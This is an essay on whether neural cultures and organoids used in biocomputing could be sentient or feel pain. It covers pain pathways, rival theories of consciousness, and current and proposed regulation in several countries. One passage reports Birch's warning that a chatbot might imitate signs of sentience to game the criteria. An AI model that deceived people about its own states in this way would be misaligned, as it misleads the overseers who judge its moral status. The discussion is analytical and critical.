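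For a functionalist, whether a signal feels bad depends on the role it plays, regardless of whether it is chemical or electrical. A bad feeling should involve the system itself evaluating something as bad and using that evaluation to guide a range of decisions. In the Pong and pole-balancing experiments, the software determined what counted as failure, and the tissue only received the resulting stimulation.

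Seth would look for a threat to a living body, so a penalty that reduced the oxygen supply or made the fluid too acidic should worry him more than any pattern of pulses. On Lane's account, which ties feeling to membrane voltage, all electrical stimulation might matter, including the signal after a hit. Under IIT, only the cause-and-effect structure inside the tissue would matter, not whether a signal was labelled "reward" or "penalty".

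Training a culture only with rewards would therefore be a less reliable precaution than it seems. It might help under Solms's theory, but withholding a reward the culture expected would also be a prediction error. Under Lane's theory, a strong electrical reward could be worse than a weak electrical penalty.

A patient with a transplanted organoid might one day be able to say whether training signals hurt. *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* proposes using closed-loop stimulation to help transplanted organoids work with a patient's brain. But the feeling might depend on the rest of the patient's brain, so the patient's answer would reveal little about the same tissue in a dish.

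### A pain pathway in a dish

The training signals in the Pong and navigation experiments went to neurons that don't normally detect injury. Kim, Imaizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway*, built something closer to the human pain system by joining four organoids in a row. One represented the sensory neurons that carry signals from the body, and the other three represented part of the spinal cord, the thalamus and the part of the cortex that processes touch.

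Goldman (2025), in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish*, reports that each organoid had close to a million cells. After about 100 days together, the organoids had formed a chain roughly a centimetre long, and waves of activity passed from the sensory end to the cortical end. Capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, immediately set off more waves when the team applied it to the sensory organoid.

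The team also altered Nav1.7, a protein that helps sensory neurons fire. Some people inherit a version that makes them extremely sensitive to pain, while others lack a working version and can't feel pain. The version that increases sensitivity made the waves more frequent. When the team disabled the protein, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-causing chemical, but the rest of the chain no longer fired in step with them. The assembloid therefore reproduces an important feature of how pain signals travel.

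Sergiu Pașca, who led the work, says the assembloids don't feel pain, because other parts of the brain have to process the signals before a person has an unpleasant experience. In The Scientist's article *Neural assembloids recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish*, the pain researcher Kirsty Bannister says the assembloids "cannot model the pain experience". She would like a model that includes the descending pathway, through which the brain adjusts pain signals in the spinal cord.

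Pașca's reason is the stronger one. People who take morphine sometimes say that they still feel pain but no longer mind it, which suggests that detecting pain and finding it unpleasant are partly separate. The assembloid models a pathway more closely tied to detecting pain. The missing descending pathway is less reassuring, because in a person it often reduces pain. But Pașca's reason applies only while the other brain regions are missing, and researchers could add more of them. His laboratory is also trying to make the assembloids mature faster so that they can model the adult pathway.

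### Looking for the signs of pain used in animals

Researchers can't ask animals about pain either, so they combine several kinds of evidence. Jonathan Birch and colleagues used eight markers in a 2021 review of octopuses, crabs and related animals. The table applies these markers to tissue.

| Marker | Cortical culture or organoid | Sensory-pathway assembloid |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors, which detect damage | No | Yes |
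| Brain regions that combine different senses | No | Cortical tissue, but no clear sign of this ability |
| Connections from nociceptors to those regions | No | Connections to cortical tissue |
| Painkillers change the response to harm | No nociceptors to test | Possible to test in cells, but not in behaviour |
| Trade-offs between harm and reward | Possible to test in a closed loop | Possible only with an added closed loop |
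| Protecting an injury | No | No |
| Learning to avoid harm | Learning to avoid pulses not known to be harmful | Not shown |
| Seeking painkillers when injured | Possible only with an added drug supply | Possible only with an added drug supply |

A response to painkillers, used as a marker of pain, can lose its value as evidence in isolated tissue. Zheng Ao and colleagues grew spinal organoids that included sensory neurons. According to *Modelling skeletal pain harnessing tissue engineering*, the organoids responded to mustard oil, capsaicin, velvet ant venom and heat. *Organoids-on-a-chip* reports that the team also tested potential pain treatments, including THC, the main active chemical in cannabis, and ProTx-II, a tarantula toxin that blocks Nav1.7. A drug of this kind can quiet a sensory neuron whether or not anyone feels pain. In an animal, it provides evidence of pain because it changes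 the whole animal's behaviour, for example if a limping animal starts to walk normally.

A better test would look for trade-offs. Hermit crabs given an electric shock are more likely to leave their shell if it is a kind they like less. This suggests that they weigh the shock against the value of the shell, since a simple reflex wouldn't depend on the shell. An experimenter could try something similar with the cultures that searched a grid for food, sending them random pulses whenever the agent took the shortest route. If a culture accepted weak pulses to reach the food sooner but took a longer route to avoid strong ones, it would be doing more than automatically avoiding pulses.

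Even if a culture clearly made this trade-off, that would be weaker evidence of pain than the same behaviour in a crab. A short program can make the same trade-off if a programmer assigns one number to the food and another to the pulses. The crab's behaviour evolved to protect its body, and crabs show other markers of pain. In the dish, the experimenter would have chosen both the reward and the penalty, and neither would affect whether the cells lived.

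The Pong cultures had no nociceptors. The pain-pathway assembloids do, and an experimenter could also give an assembloid a task by letting it control a game and stimulating its sensory neurons whenever it made a mistake. It might learn to avoid a signal that would usually cause pain in a human body. If it also contained the brain regions that make pain unpleasant, Pașca's reason for thinking that the assembloids feel nothing would no longer apply to it.

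## What each view implies for rules on biocomputing

An avoidance rule limits what people may build, in order to prevent the creation of sentient systems. It would be an obvious fit for an assembloid that had damage-detecting neurons, the brain regions that make pain unpleasant, and a game to play. Most designs are less extreme, and people with different theories of consciousness would restrict different features. Nobody can check a device for sentience directly, so a workable rule has to limit something a laboratory can measure, such as the number of cells or the way they connect.

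### Limits on living tissue

A biological naturalist has no reason to restrict ordinary chips and should put the limits on neural tissue. Rules could limit the tissue's size, maturity, rhythms or lifespan, or which brain regions it combines.

A size limit is the easiest of these rules to check but the hardest to justify. Birch doesn't find the small size of organoids reassuring, because he takes seriously the possibility that bees are sentient. Having many neurons doesn't guarantee consciousness either. The human cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet people born without a cerebellum can develop normally apart from problems with movement. A cap on cell numbers might still limit how much organisation a piece of tissue can contain, but a laboratory could build a worrying circuit without exceeding it.

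Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, propose a limit based on maturity. Some estimates suggest that a fetus becomes conscious at about 25 weeks and can feel pain at about 30. Koplin and Savulescu allow for consciousness as early as 20 weeks, and would apply no special restrictions to an organoid until it resembles the brain of a 20-week fetus. Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, point to a suggestion that fetuses could be sentient from 12 weeks, when the first known connections from the thalamus reach the layer beneath the developing cortex. They think estimates about fetuses are too uncertain to guide rules for organoids. The mismatch between an organoid's cells and its overall structure would also make such a limit hard to apply.

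Limits on brain regions and rhythms fit biological theories of consciousness more closely. Seth's view gives a reason to be careful about adding tissue that normally regulates the body or letting a culture control its own life support. Godfrey-Smith's view gives a reason to stop when large-scale rhythms persist and change with the input, particularly if the tissue also senses and acts. A laboratory could watch for such rhythms with the electrodes it already uses, although nobody has said how strong they would have to be.

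A limit on lifespan would indirectly restrict maturity and rhythms. A three-month limit, for example, would have ended Trujillo and colleagues' experiment before their organoids developed a faster rhythm. But a company that needed one working organoid all year would have to grow four in succession instead of one, though each would be less likely to become sentient.

On Lane's account, none of these limits would help much, because even a young neuron in a small dish has the membrane voltage that he connects with feeling.

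### Limits on organisation

A functionalist should restrict what a system can do, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. The main features to limit are a global workspace, a model of the system's own states, and flexible valuation, the ability to weigh good and bad outcomes against each other in many kinds of decision. Valuation matters most if the aim is to prevent suffering rather than consciousness in general.

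*The problem of artificial suffering*, a forum post about Metzinger's work, reports his argument that removing any one of his four conditions for suffering would prevent artificial suffering. If so, an engineer could choose the condition that is easiest to remove. A route-planning program, for example, can compare good and bad routes without a model of itself. The approach fails if any of the four conditions is not necessary for suffering.

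Limits on a system's design also fail if the system develops the missing feature by itself. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, would treat an AI system as a serious candidate for sentience if it showed signs of having learned to recreate something like a workspace, even if nobody had designed it to. The same reasoning applies to organoids, which build their own connections. A functionalist rule therefore requires inspections after training or growth as well as limits on the original design.

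Birch also warns that once the criteria for sentience are known, a system or its designer may game them. A chatbot might imitate signs of sentience, while a company trying to avoid restrictions would want to hide such signs, perhaps by spreading a workspace across several products. Neurons in a dish aren't trained on human writing about consciousness, but the companies that sell them could still design their products to avoid a rule.

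### Limits on physical loops

If integrated information theory is right, rules should depend on the hardware. Ordinary digital chips would need hardly any restrictions, whatever software they ran. Neural tissue would need restrictions, and so would a neuromorphic chip with enough physical feedback between its parts. Since nobody can calculate a culture's Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, a rule would have to use rough guides, such as how many neurons belong to one recurrent network and how densely they connect in both directions.

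One way to follow such a rule is to divide a large device into small dishes joined by digital electronics, as in HIVE. This would limit how much any one dish could experience. But it might create many subjects instead of one, and there is no way to decide from the theory which is worse.

Birch would not base precautions on the full version of integrated information theory. He calls it highly speculative and thinks it should be confined to academic discussion until it has better evidence. The lack of evidence is a good reason not to ban a promising device on this theory alone, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the theory when two designs work equally well and one has fewer feedback loops.

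### Where the rules agree and conflict

The table shows how several changes to a design would affect the risk of sentience on each view.

| Change | Biological naturalism | Functionalism | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| More neurons of the same kind in a dish | Little change | Little change | Higher if they form one recurrent network |
| Two-way connections between several brain regions | Higher | Higher | Higher |
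| A culture that controls its own life support | Higher | Higher if it has to weigh competing needs | Little change |
| A workspace and self-model in software on an ordinary chip | No change | Higher | Almost no change |
| The same program on a chip with physical feedback | Little change | No change | Higher |
| The same computation in neurons instead of a chip | Higher | No change | Higher |

All three views give a reason for caution about assembloids with two-way connections between brain regions. These connections could make the tissue's rhythms more like a brain's, allow one region to send information back to another, and make the whole harder to divide. A rule requiring review before anyone builds such an assembloid is the easiest to defend, because people can support it for different reasons.

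The rules conflict most over software. A regulator who followed only the biological rule would ignore advanced agents, while one who followed only the functionalist rule might inspect them closely and leave living cultures alone.

### Moving work from chips to neurons

Biocomputing companies hope to save energy by giving neurons work that chips now do. If the neurons carried out the same computation as the chip, the risk of sentience would stay the same on the functionalist view and rise on the other two. The risk could fall only if the neurons did something simpler than the software they replaced. The neurons in present devices do very simple things, so they replace very little computing.

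A functionalist should also consider that if running an agent cost a tenth as much, a company might use the savings to run ten times as many, each with the same chance of being sentient.

The energy savings also depend on larger amounts of tissue. Suppose a CL1's power draw of 22.7 watts stayed the same as the culture grew. To use less than a thousand times as much energy per neuron as a human brain does, the unit would need about:

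22.7 W ÷ (1,000 × 20 W ÷ 86 billion) ≈ 98 million neurons

That is more than a mouse has, so a size limit well below a mouse brain would prevent most of the saving in a device built like the CL1. Companies might avoid the conflict by having many small dishes share pumps and electronics. A supporter of integrated information theory could accept this too, provided the links between dishes were digital.

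Many future devices may be hybrids in which software plans and tissue learns from feedback. *Integrating neural organoids and AI* (2026) raises the question of whether such combinations increase the risk of artificial consciousness. An inspector could approve the tissue under a biological rule and the software under a functionalist one without considering what they do together. Seth describes a mixed position in which consciousness is a computation that only living systems can carry out. On that view, the inspector's omission would be serious, and the most worrying hybrid is one in which living tissue takes over computations previously done in software.

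### A worked example with three theories

Someone unsure which theory is right can combine them. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the calculation, and they leave out every other theory. Suppose they compare a flat culture that steers through a grid with an advanced software agent on ordinary chips.

| Theory | Confidence in the theory | Chance that the culture is sentient if the theory is true | Chance that the agent is sentient if the theory is true |
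|---|---|---|---|
| Biological naturalism | 30% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Functionalism | 50% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Integrated information theory | 20% | 0.1% | 0% |

The total for each system is the sum of its chances under the three theories, weighted by the person's confidence in them:

Culture: 0.3 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.085%

Agent: 0.3 × 0% + 0.5 × 1% + 0.2 × 0% = 0.5%

The agent is about six times as likely to be sentient as the culture, even though it has no chance of being sentient under two of the three theories. All of the agent's probability comes from functionalism, so the person would have to become much less confident in functionalism to reverse the ranking. Their confidence in it would have to fall below about 14%, assuming they kept dividing the rest between the other two theories in the same proportion.

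The ranking would also reverse if the culture's chance under biological naturalism rose from 0.2% to more than about 1.6%, or if the agent's chance under functionalism fell from 1% to less than 0.17%. Better evidence about how an agent works could therefore matter as much as progress on the theories.

Researchers could also reverse the ranking by changing the tissue. If an assembloid with several connected regions had a 5% chance of being sentient under biological naturalism, 1% under functionalism and 2% under integrated information theory, its total would be 2.4%, nearly five times the agent's 0.5%. If a company moved the agent's whole computation into living tissue, the agent's chance under functionalism would stay at 1%. If its chance under each of the other two theories were 5%, its total would rise to 3%.

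These are the chances for a single agent or culture, and the ranking can reverse again depending on how many of each exist. With 1,000 agents and 10,000 cultures, the expected number of sentient systems would be 5 among the agents and 8.5 among the cultures. On this measure, cultures become the larger concern once there are about six for every agent.

But an average can be misleading, because identical copies of an agent are probably either all sentient or all not. A million copies would average 5,000 sentient agents, but it would be more accurate to say that there is a 0.5% chance that all million are sentient and a 99.5% chance that none are. Cultures differ more in their wiring, so some might be sentient and others not. Someone who wants above all to avoid a small chance of an enormous disaster should worry more about the agents than they would from the averages alone.

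The expected amount of sentience also depends on how long a system runs. If a culture runs for 100 days, a 0.085% chance of sentience amounts to about two expected hours of sentience. An agent that works for eight hours has a higher chance of sentience but adds only 0.04 expected hours. These figures don't measure how good or bad the experiences would be.

### How much evidence should trigger precautions?

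Birch thinks the uncertainty is too great for people to agree on precise probabilities, but he expects that review bodies can weigh risks in broad terms. Most proposals instead specify what kind of evidence should be enough to justify precautions.

Takuya Niikawa, Tsutomu Sawai and colleagues make the most cautious proposal. As Croxford and Bayne explain, they would proceed for now as if current organoids were conscious. They would make this assumption about any system when theories disagree about whether it is conscious and treating it as unconscious would do it more harm than good. Nobody can tell whether an organoid is conscious, they argue, but assuming that it is leaves researchers with the easier question of what it might experience, which they can study through its structure and activity. Researchers could then rank organoids by their capacity for good and bad experiences and use the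 lowest-ranked ones that would serve their purpose.

The drawback is that nearly all neural tissue would need at least some consideration. The main objection is that the assumption covers too much, since panpsychists attribute consciousness to all matter. Niikawa and colleagues reply that researchers may drop the assumption if it would greatly harm others and most theories imply that the system isn't conscious. Most theories do imply this about today's organoids, so medical researchers might be able to drop the assumption immediately. They would then have to weigh the theories against each other, a difficult task that the assumption was supposed to postpone.

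Birch and Browning propose taking precautions when an organoid contains structures or mechanisms that are sufficient for consciousness according to at least one serious and credible theory. Browning and Veit (2023) restate this approach. The bar is deliberately low, but the precautions have to be proportionate to the risk. One possible precaution is an ethical review like those for animal experiments.

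Birch later made the standard more precise by defining a "sentience candidate". The evidence about such a system must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and must be detailed enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. A system that falls short may still be an "investigation priority" if human activity affects it and further research could plausibly make it a candidate.

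Birch proposes a "brainstem rule", under which an organoid is a sentience candidate if it grows, or connects to, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. Supporters of rival theories can accept this rule, whether they think, as Merker does, that the top of the brainstem can produce consciousness or that the brainstem only switches it on.

An artificial brainstem would count too. Birch describes a device that would detect the tissue's needs, rank them by urgency, coordinate its responses and regulate its arousal. The pumps and incubators in present systems don't do this. But a company that let an organoid control its own life support, and used electronics to move it between active and resting states, could come close to creating a sentience candidate without growing any brainstem tissue.

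Birch suggests either a ban on that type of organoid or a review that weighs harms against benefits. He wants the public to help decide, for example through a citizens' panel. He also rejects the idea that tissue without damage-detecting neurons cannot feel pain, because people can feel pain in a limb they have lost.

The burden of this standard is mainly extra reviews, with a ban in some cases. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which theories are credible. Birch and Browning accept Merker's theory as serious even though they say it has few supporters and fairly weak evidence, while Birch excludes the full version of integrated information theory. The brainstem rule also gives little guidance on flat cultures, because it identifies one way to become a sentience candidate and leaves open whether tissue without a brainstem could qualify in another way.

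Croxford and Bayne would take precautions only on reasonable suspicion, meaning that consciousness is a live possibility on assumptions that experts broadly accept. Newborn babies, many animals and some patients with severe brain damage meet this standard. They argue that almost anything, including plants and certain mathematical networks, could be conscious on some account of consciousness, so being unable to rule it out is not enough to justify precautions.

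This approach might leave a sentient system unprotected because only a minority of experts accept the theory that implies it is sentient. Experts can also broadly agree on a mistake. Birch recounts that surgeons in the 1980s did not routinely give newborn babies anaesthetics, until a public campaign changed the practice and later evidence supported the change. Unlike those babies, a cell culture cannot cry and has no parents to campaign for it, so it would depend entirely on experts changing their minds.

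**Waiting for warning signs.** *How should we handle the Possibility of Sentience?* (2026), a paper on neural organoids in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, sets a higher bar. It recommends stronger duties only when warning signs in an organoid match the predictions of more than one theory. Such signs would include a working circuit between the thalamus and the cortex, or sustained, stimulus-dependent activity that exceeds accepted thresholds for complexity. Researchers would then have to justify continuing, and might have to follow animal-welfare standards or pause. The paper's reason is that "it is possible that organoids are sentient" can mean either that sentience is likely or merely that nobody has shown it to be impossible, and only the first should lead to restrictions.

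This standard avoids needless restrictions on today's organoids, but precautions could come too late. Theories that differ on the basic nature of consciousness may never share a warning sign, even if one of them is right. Because there is no accepted complexity threshold for organoids, a circuit that researchers can see in the tissue is for now a more useful warning sign than a complexity score.

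McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, points out that anyone who waits for better evidence faces a difficulty, because finding the line between organoids that can suffer and those that can't might require creating some that can. Starting with simple tissue and adding one feature at a time would reduce this risk but not remove it.

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a **worldwide moratorium until 2050** on research meant to create artificial consciousness or known to risk creating it. His reason, according to *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), is that conscious machines could cause a global explosion of suffering. He wants researchers to refine the ban as they learn more about consciousness and suffering.

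A moratorium could mean decades of lost research, depending on how broadly regulators interpret "risks". *Questioning the Moratorium* objects that the argument for a moratorium depends on a category error, treating something as a kind of thing it isn't. That objection is strong if machines can't have experiences at all, but anyone unsure about this still has a reason for caution.

Metzinger's ban covers consciousness in "post-biotic" systems, a term that fits computers better than living neurons. If regulators applied it only to chips, companies might move risky projects into neural tissue. If biological naturalists are right, that would shift work from systems that can't be conscious to ones that might be. The word "knowingly" in the ban creates another gap, because a developer who sincerely believes that software can't be conscious doesn't knowingly risk making it so. A moratorium would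 work better if it named specific designs.

### The cost of too much caution

Koplin and Savulescu argue that pursuing organoid research is a moral duty because it could help many people. Scientists have already used brain organoids to study autism, schizophrenia and how the Zika virus stunts fetal brain growth. A rule that delayed such work for the sake of tissue that feels nothing would harm patients without protecting anyone.

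Excessive caution could also harm animals. Suppose a study needs either 100 mice or 1,000 organoids, and each sentient individual would suffer equally. The mice are almost certainly sentient, so using them would harm about 100 individuals. Using organoids would do less expected harm unless each had more than a 10% chance of being sentient. At the 0.085% chance in the invented example, the expected number of sentient organoids would be less than one. Birch therefore warns against rules that favour experiments on clearly sentient animals over those on organoids that might be sentient.

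Koplin and Savulescu suggest that a conscious organoid might suffer from a lack of sensory input, so leaving it unstimulated as a precaution could harm it. They also suggest that scientists could edit its genes to reduce its capacity for consciousness or prevent it from feeling pain. That might be better than forbidding a valuable experiment, but no one knows which genes to edit.

Birch and Browning don't think the loss of medical benefits is a good reason to avoid regulation altogether. A review can approve a study whose benefits outweigh its harms, and people don't usually accept lost benefits as a reason to leave animal research unregulated. How much benefit is lost depends largely on whether a rule requires a review or imposes a ban.

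Koplin and Savulescu would permit research on a possibly conscious organoid only if non-sentient material couldn't serve the same purpose and the benefits justified the harm. A company selling computing time on such tissue would find it hard to meet these conditions, since a small program on an ordinary chip can already steer through a grid or play Pong. A scientist studying how human neurons learn could meet them more easily, because a chip can't show this. If both sent the same pulses to the same kind of tissue, a rule based on purpose would allow the experiment and forbid the sale, even though any suffering would be the same.

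## How biocomputing and organoid research are governed now

Current law barely covers experiments on neural cultures or their sale, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. Countries usually have one set of research rules for people and another for animals, and a neural culture is neither. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, told Lius in *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* that review boards protect human subjects and animal-care committees protect animals, but nobody is "looking at the organoids as organoids".

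### Where the law stops

The gap is easiest to see by following a skin sample through the rules in England, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes them:

1. Donation. The Human Tissue Act 2004 governs the removal, storage and use of the skin, and requires the donor's consent.
2. Reprogramming. A laboratory turns the skin cells into stem cells. The Act excludes material created outside the body, so the Human Tissue Authority's powers end here.
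3. Growth. The stem cells become an organoid. No statute or regulator covers it.
4. Use. If researchers transplant the organoid into a rat, they need Home Office licences, because the rat is a protected animal. If they connect it to an electrode array instead, they don't.

Embryo law stops applying once a laboratory has made an embryonic stem cell line. The UK Stem Cell Bank then reviews projects that use the line, but it isn't a statutory regulator. The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) says organoid research falls within its remit if it involves people or their tissue, but that it doesn't regulate the scientific or technical side.

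In 2022, Britain passed an Act recognising octopuses and crabs as sentient, despite incomplete evidence. A 2021 review that assessed both groups against eight markers of pain influenced the Act. It would be harder to recognise organoids in this way, because several of the markers depend on behaviour that isolated tissue can't show.

The US National Academies' *Oversight and Governance* describes American oversight as a mixture of federal and state law, institutional committees, funders' decisions and non-binding guidelines. According to the Nuffield Council, organoids made from reprogrammed adult cells are largely unregulated at the federal level, and private funders can support work that the federal government won't. Heidt reported in *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models* that the Academies' 2021 study found existing oversight sufficient.

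Greely is less comfortable about the future. In Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), he said that an assembloid of 20 connected organoids could be about the size of a mouse brain. With one or two million neurons per organoid, it would have 20 to 40 million, compared with a mouse's 70 million. He pointed out that research that hurts mice is regulated, but that nobody regulates the assembloid.

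In the European Union, Germany strictly regulates where cells come from but has few rules about what they turn into. Researchers there need a licence to use embryonic stem cell lines, and may use only lines that were made before May 2007. These restrictions don't cover reprogrammed adult cells, although they can grow into the same kinds of organoid. The rules do little about sentience, because under the theories of consciousness that scientists apply to organoids, it makes no difference whether a neuron came from an embryo or from skin. Germany's national academy of sciences considers the rules adequate for organoids in a dish, but wants continued monitoring and a specialised review of transplants into animals' brains. The EU has also funded a research project on the problem, whose report, HYBRIDA (2022), has an annex on ten uncertainties about what kind of thing an organoid is.

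China has gone furthest in its written guidance. In April 2025 a national ethics committee issued guidelines for organoid research, which the Nuffield Council believes are the first of their kind. They call for specialised review committees and several methods of monitoring neural organoids for signs of emerging consciousness, including recordings of electrical activity. According to an English commentary, however, the guidelines set no numerical thresholds. A laboratory could therefore monitor its organoids as recommended without knowing at what reading it should stop.

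A working group of scientists, ethicists and lawyers met in Singapore in 2024 to consider human brain organoid research in the Asia-Pacific region. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's conclusions that organoids fit poorly into existing legal categories, that standards differ between countries, and that regulation should adapt as the science changes. These are academics' recommendations and have no legal force in any country.

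### The stem-cell guidelines

Many laboratories rely on guidelines from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). The guidelines aren't law, but some funders require compliance and journals check for it. Under the ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities*, a specialised committee decides which category a project belongs to, whether it is permissible and how to monitor it. Some research is exempt from this process.

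The ISSCR guidelines don't require specialised review for organoids in a dish, however complex they are. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of a conference at Asilomar in California, identifies this as a gap. The society finds no current evidence that organoids are conscious or feel pain, and asks researchers to be aware of issues that may arise as organoids mature or as laboratories join them together. ISSCR (2025) lists the guidelines' main subjects as embryos, embryo models, chimeras, organoids and genome editing, and doesn't include computing.

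The 2025 update changed only the sections on embryo models, so the text on organoids still dates from 2021. Insoo Hyun, who led the work on organoids for that version, said in 2021 that he expected no real concerns about consciousness for the next five years, because organoids were too small and too rudimentary and nobody had connected them to outside stimuli. Those five years are now over. The first two reasons still mostly hold, but closed-loop systems are designed to connect tissue to outside stimuli.

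### The Nuffield proposals

In May 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics advised against new legislation for now, because organoids lack the biological complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience. It proposed that tissue banks, regulators, funders and journal editors write shared guidance instead. The guidance would define sentience for this purpose and identify features that should prompt closer ethical review, without implying that the research is wrong or has to stop.

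The Council suggests starting with three kinds of feature. The first is biological complexity comparable to that of humans or protected animals. The second is an environment that lets the tissue interact with the outside world, including through a computer. The third is the purpose of the research, such as reproducing responses to pain. A closed loop could therefore prompt a review even if the tissue were unremarkable.

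It's less clear whether the guidance would cover the CL1. The Council writes about "neural organoids and similar models" and treats three-dimensional, self-organising tissue as the core of that category, whereas Cortical Labs uses flat cultures. The Asilomar participants and the Chinese committee also concentrated on organoids. A company could stay outside such rules by growing its neurons in flat cultures, even though a flat culture in a closed loop may come closer to sensing and acting than an unstimulated organoid. Ishida and colleagues argue that flat cultures and organoids lie on a spectrum. If they are right, it would make more sense for the guidance to cover human neural tissue in general, with scrutiny depending on what the tissue can do.

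The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also wants institutions, including companies, to log every organoid project. A British university may not know how many it has, because researchers don't have to register basic research with it.

The British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026) reported in July that interested organisations had met and agreed to form the alliance, with the Nuffield Council coordinating it. The association supports the decision not to seek new primary legislation. The alliance can publish advice but can't compel companies to follow it.

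### What came of Asilomar

Greely and the neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca organised the Asilomar conference in November 2025. More than 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and journalists attended, including Stanislas Dehaene and Peter Godfrey-Smith, who would look for different signs of sentience in an organoid.

The conference report concludes that current organoids are unlikely to be sentient, mainly because they lack a body and connections between thalamus and cortex. Participants still wanted monitoring to begin early. They suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that show evidence of sentience, and tracking sustained rhythms and signs that the tissue represents internal states. They also suggested deciding in advance which combinations of size, complexity and function should make ethical review mandatory, but they didn't choose any.

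*As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* (Prabhune, 2025) reports that the members of one panel all agreed that organoids aren't conscious, using definitions that involve forming and keeping memories. Memory is a poor test of consciousness, because people with severe amnesia are conscious and even a small program can store what it has learned. Not everyone in the field agrees with the panel. Undark reports that Alysson Muotri, whose laboratory linked an organoid to a robot, thinks organoids may already be conscious in "their own way".

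Biocomputing drew both fascination and doubt at the conference. Some participants asked whether it met a real need or whether researchers were still looking for a use for it. Others asked whether donors should consent to it separately, what moral status a hybrid of organoid and machine might have, and how to think about creating and destroying neural tissue only to compute with it. Participants left all of these questions open.

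Collins, in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*, reports a broad feeling at the meeting that fixed prohibitions could deprive patients of new treatments. The working groups generally preferred guidance to binding regulation, and several suggested that funders and journals could enforce it. Such enforcement could work well for universities, but it might have little effect on a company that sells computing time, which may need neither grants nor publications.

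The conference report, Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building Guardrails Together* (September 2026), recommends spending two to three years drafting guidelines, setting up monitoring and designing an organisation to continue the work. It warns that momentum will fade without committed funding. It also describes Worldview Studio, the firm that helped design the conference and wrote the report, as well placed to lead the next stage, so the firm has an interest in that stage going ahead. Greely gave a more modest account in February, telling Undark that most people agreed something should be "looking at" the field, but that he saw no obvious consensus on what that something should be or what looking meant.

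### A university laboratory and a cloud customer

Cortical Labs sells the CL1 for about $35,000. FinalSpark charges about $1,000 a month for remote access to its organoids, but gives some research groups free access. The Nuffield Council reports that FinalSpark's users don't have to disclose what they intend to do with the organoids.

British law doesn't require a company to have an ethics board, limit the size of its cultures or monitor them for signs of sentience, so any such step is voluntary. Ishida and colleagues, including joint first author Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, propose measuring properties linked to morally relevant traits as tissue becomes more complex. They also suggest particular care with organoids designed to reproduce the brain's reward pathways. Their proposals don't bind any company, but Cortical Labs could turn the proposed monitoring into a commitment by publishing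 which measurements it takes, how often, and what result would make it stop.

The table compares a British university laboratory that grows its own cultures with a private customer who rents organoids from FinalSpark.

| | University laboratory | Cloud customer |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for stimulating the tissue | Not needed | Not needed under British law |
| Ethical review | Local committees, without national guidance on organoids | No disclosure of purpose to the company |
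| Influence of funders and journals | Usually strong | Only if the customer wants a grant or a publication |
| Contact with cell donors | Possible, if the laboratory collects the cells | None |
| Control over the tissue | Cell types, size, age and connections | Mainly the pattern of stimulation |

The first row matters most because neither party needs a licence. Any extra oversight at the university comes from its existing habits and institutions, which may provide little. The categories also overlap, since the Bristol team that worked on Braille letters rented its organoids.

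The last row suggests different priorities for the two. A laboratory can add brain regions or grow tissue for longer, so it has far more opportunity to create something sentient. A customer mostly has to use the tissue as supplied, but could mistreat it without anyone asking why. The company is best placed to address that risk, because it controls the hardware and could block certain kinds of stimulation for every user at once.

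Remote access also weakens a Nuffield Council proposal that British tissue banks refuse cells to overseas projects that British law or ethical standards wouldn't allow. This works when a researcher requests cells for a stated purpose. But if a bank supplied a foreign company whose customers didn't disclose their plans, neither the bank nor the company would know what the cells were for.

### What donors agreed to

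Donors usually give broad consent, which allows many kinds of unspecified future research. A person who gave skin cells years ago may not know that the cells could become part of a computer. Once a laboratory has made a cell line, donors often cannot withdraw in practice. Greely thinks controversial uses need "more than just a blanket consent". Nita Farahany told the Asilomar meeting that continuing governance, perhaps with panels of patients and families, would work better than asking donors to approve projects nobody can yet foresee.

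Another option is to contact donors again when a new use appears, but this is expensive and some donors would rather be left alone. The Nuffield Council recommends the simpler step of mentioning organoid research on consent forms wherever researchers can realistically foresee it. Biocomputing is now foreseeable, so new forms could easily include it.

Some donors' worries have no scientific basis. In a 2021 survey of nearly 5,000 Americans, which Lius describes, 38% believed that an organoid could share the thoughts of the person whose cells it came from. A donor who believes this still has reason to want to know if their cells will be used to make organoids. But consent protects only the donor. If an organoid ever became sentient, the donor's consent wouldn't make hurting it acceptable.

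### Is sentience a distraction?

Ishida and colleagues call some popular fears about organoids "ethical red herrings", including the idea that organoids copy their donors' personalities. They also think that fears of imminent consciousness exaggerate what the tissue can become at this stage. They argue that such worries can divert attention from genuine problems: someone could misuse the donors' genetic information that organoids carry, the technology could have military uses, and companies may profit from donated cells without sharing the benefits. Greely also told Lius that donor consent and the welfare of animals with transplants are more reasonable concerns for now than pain in organoids.

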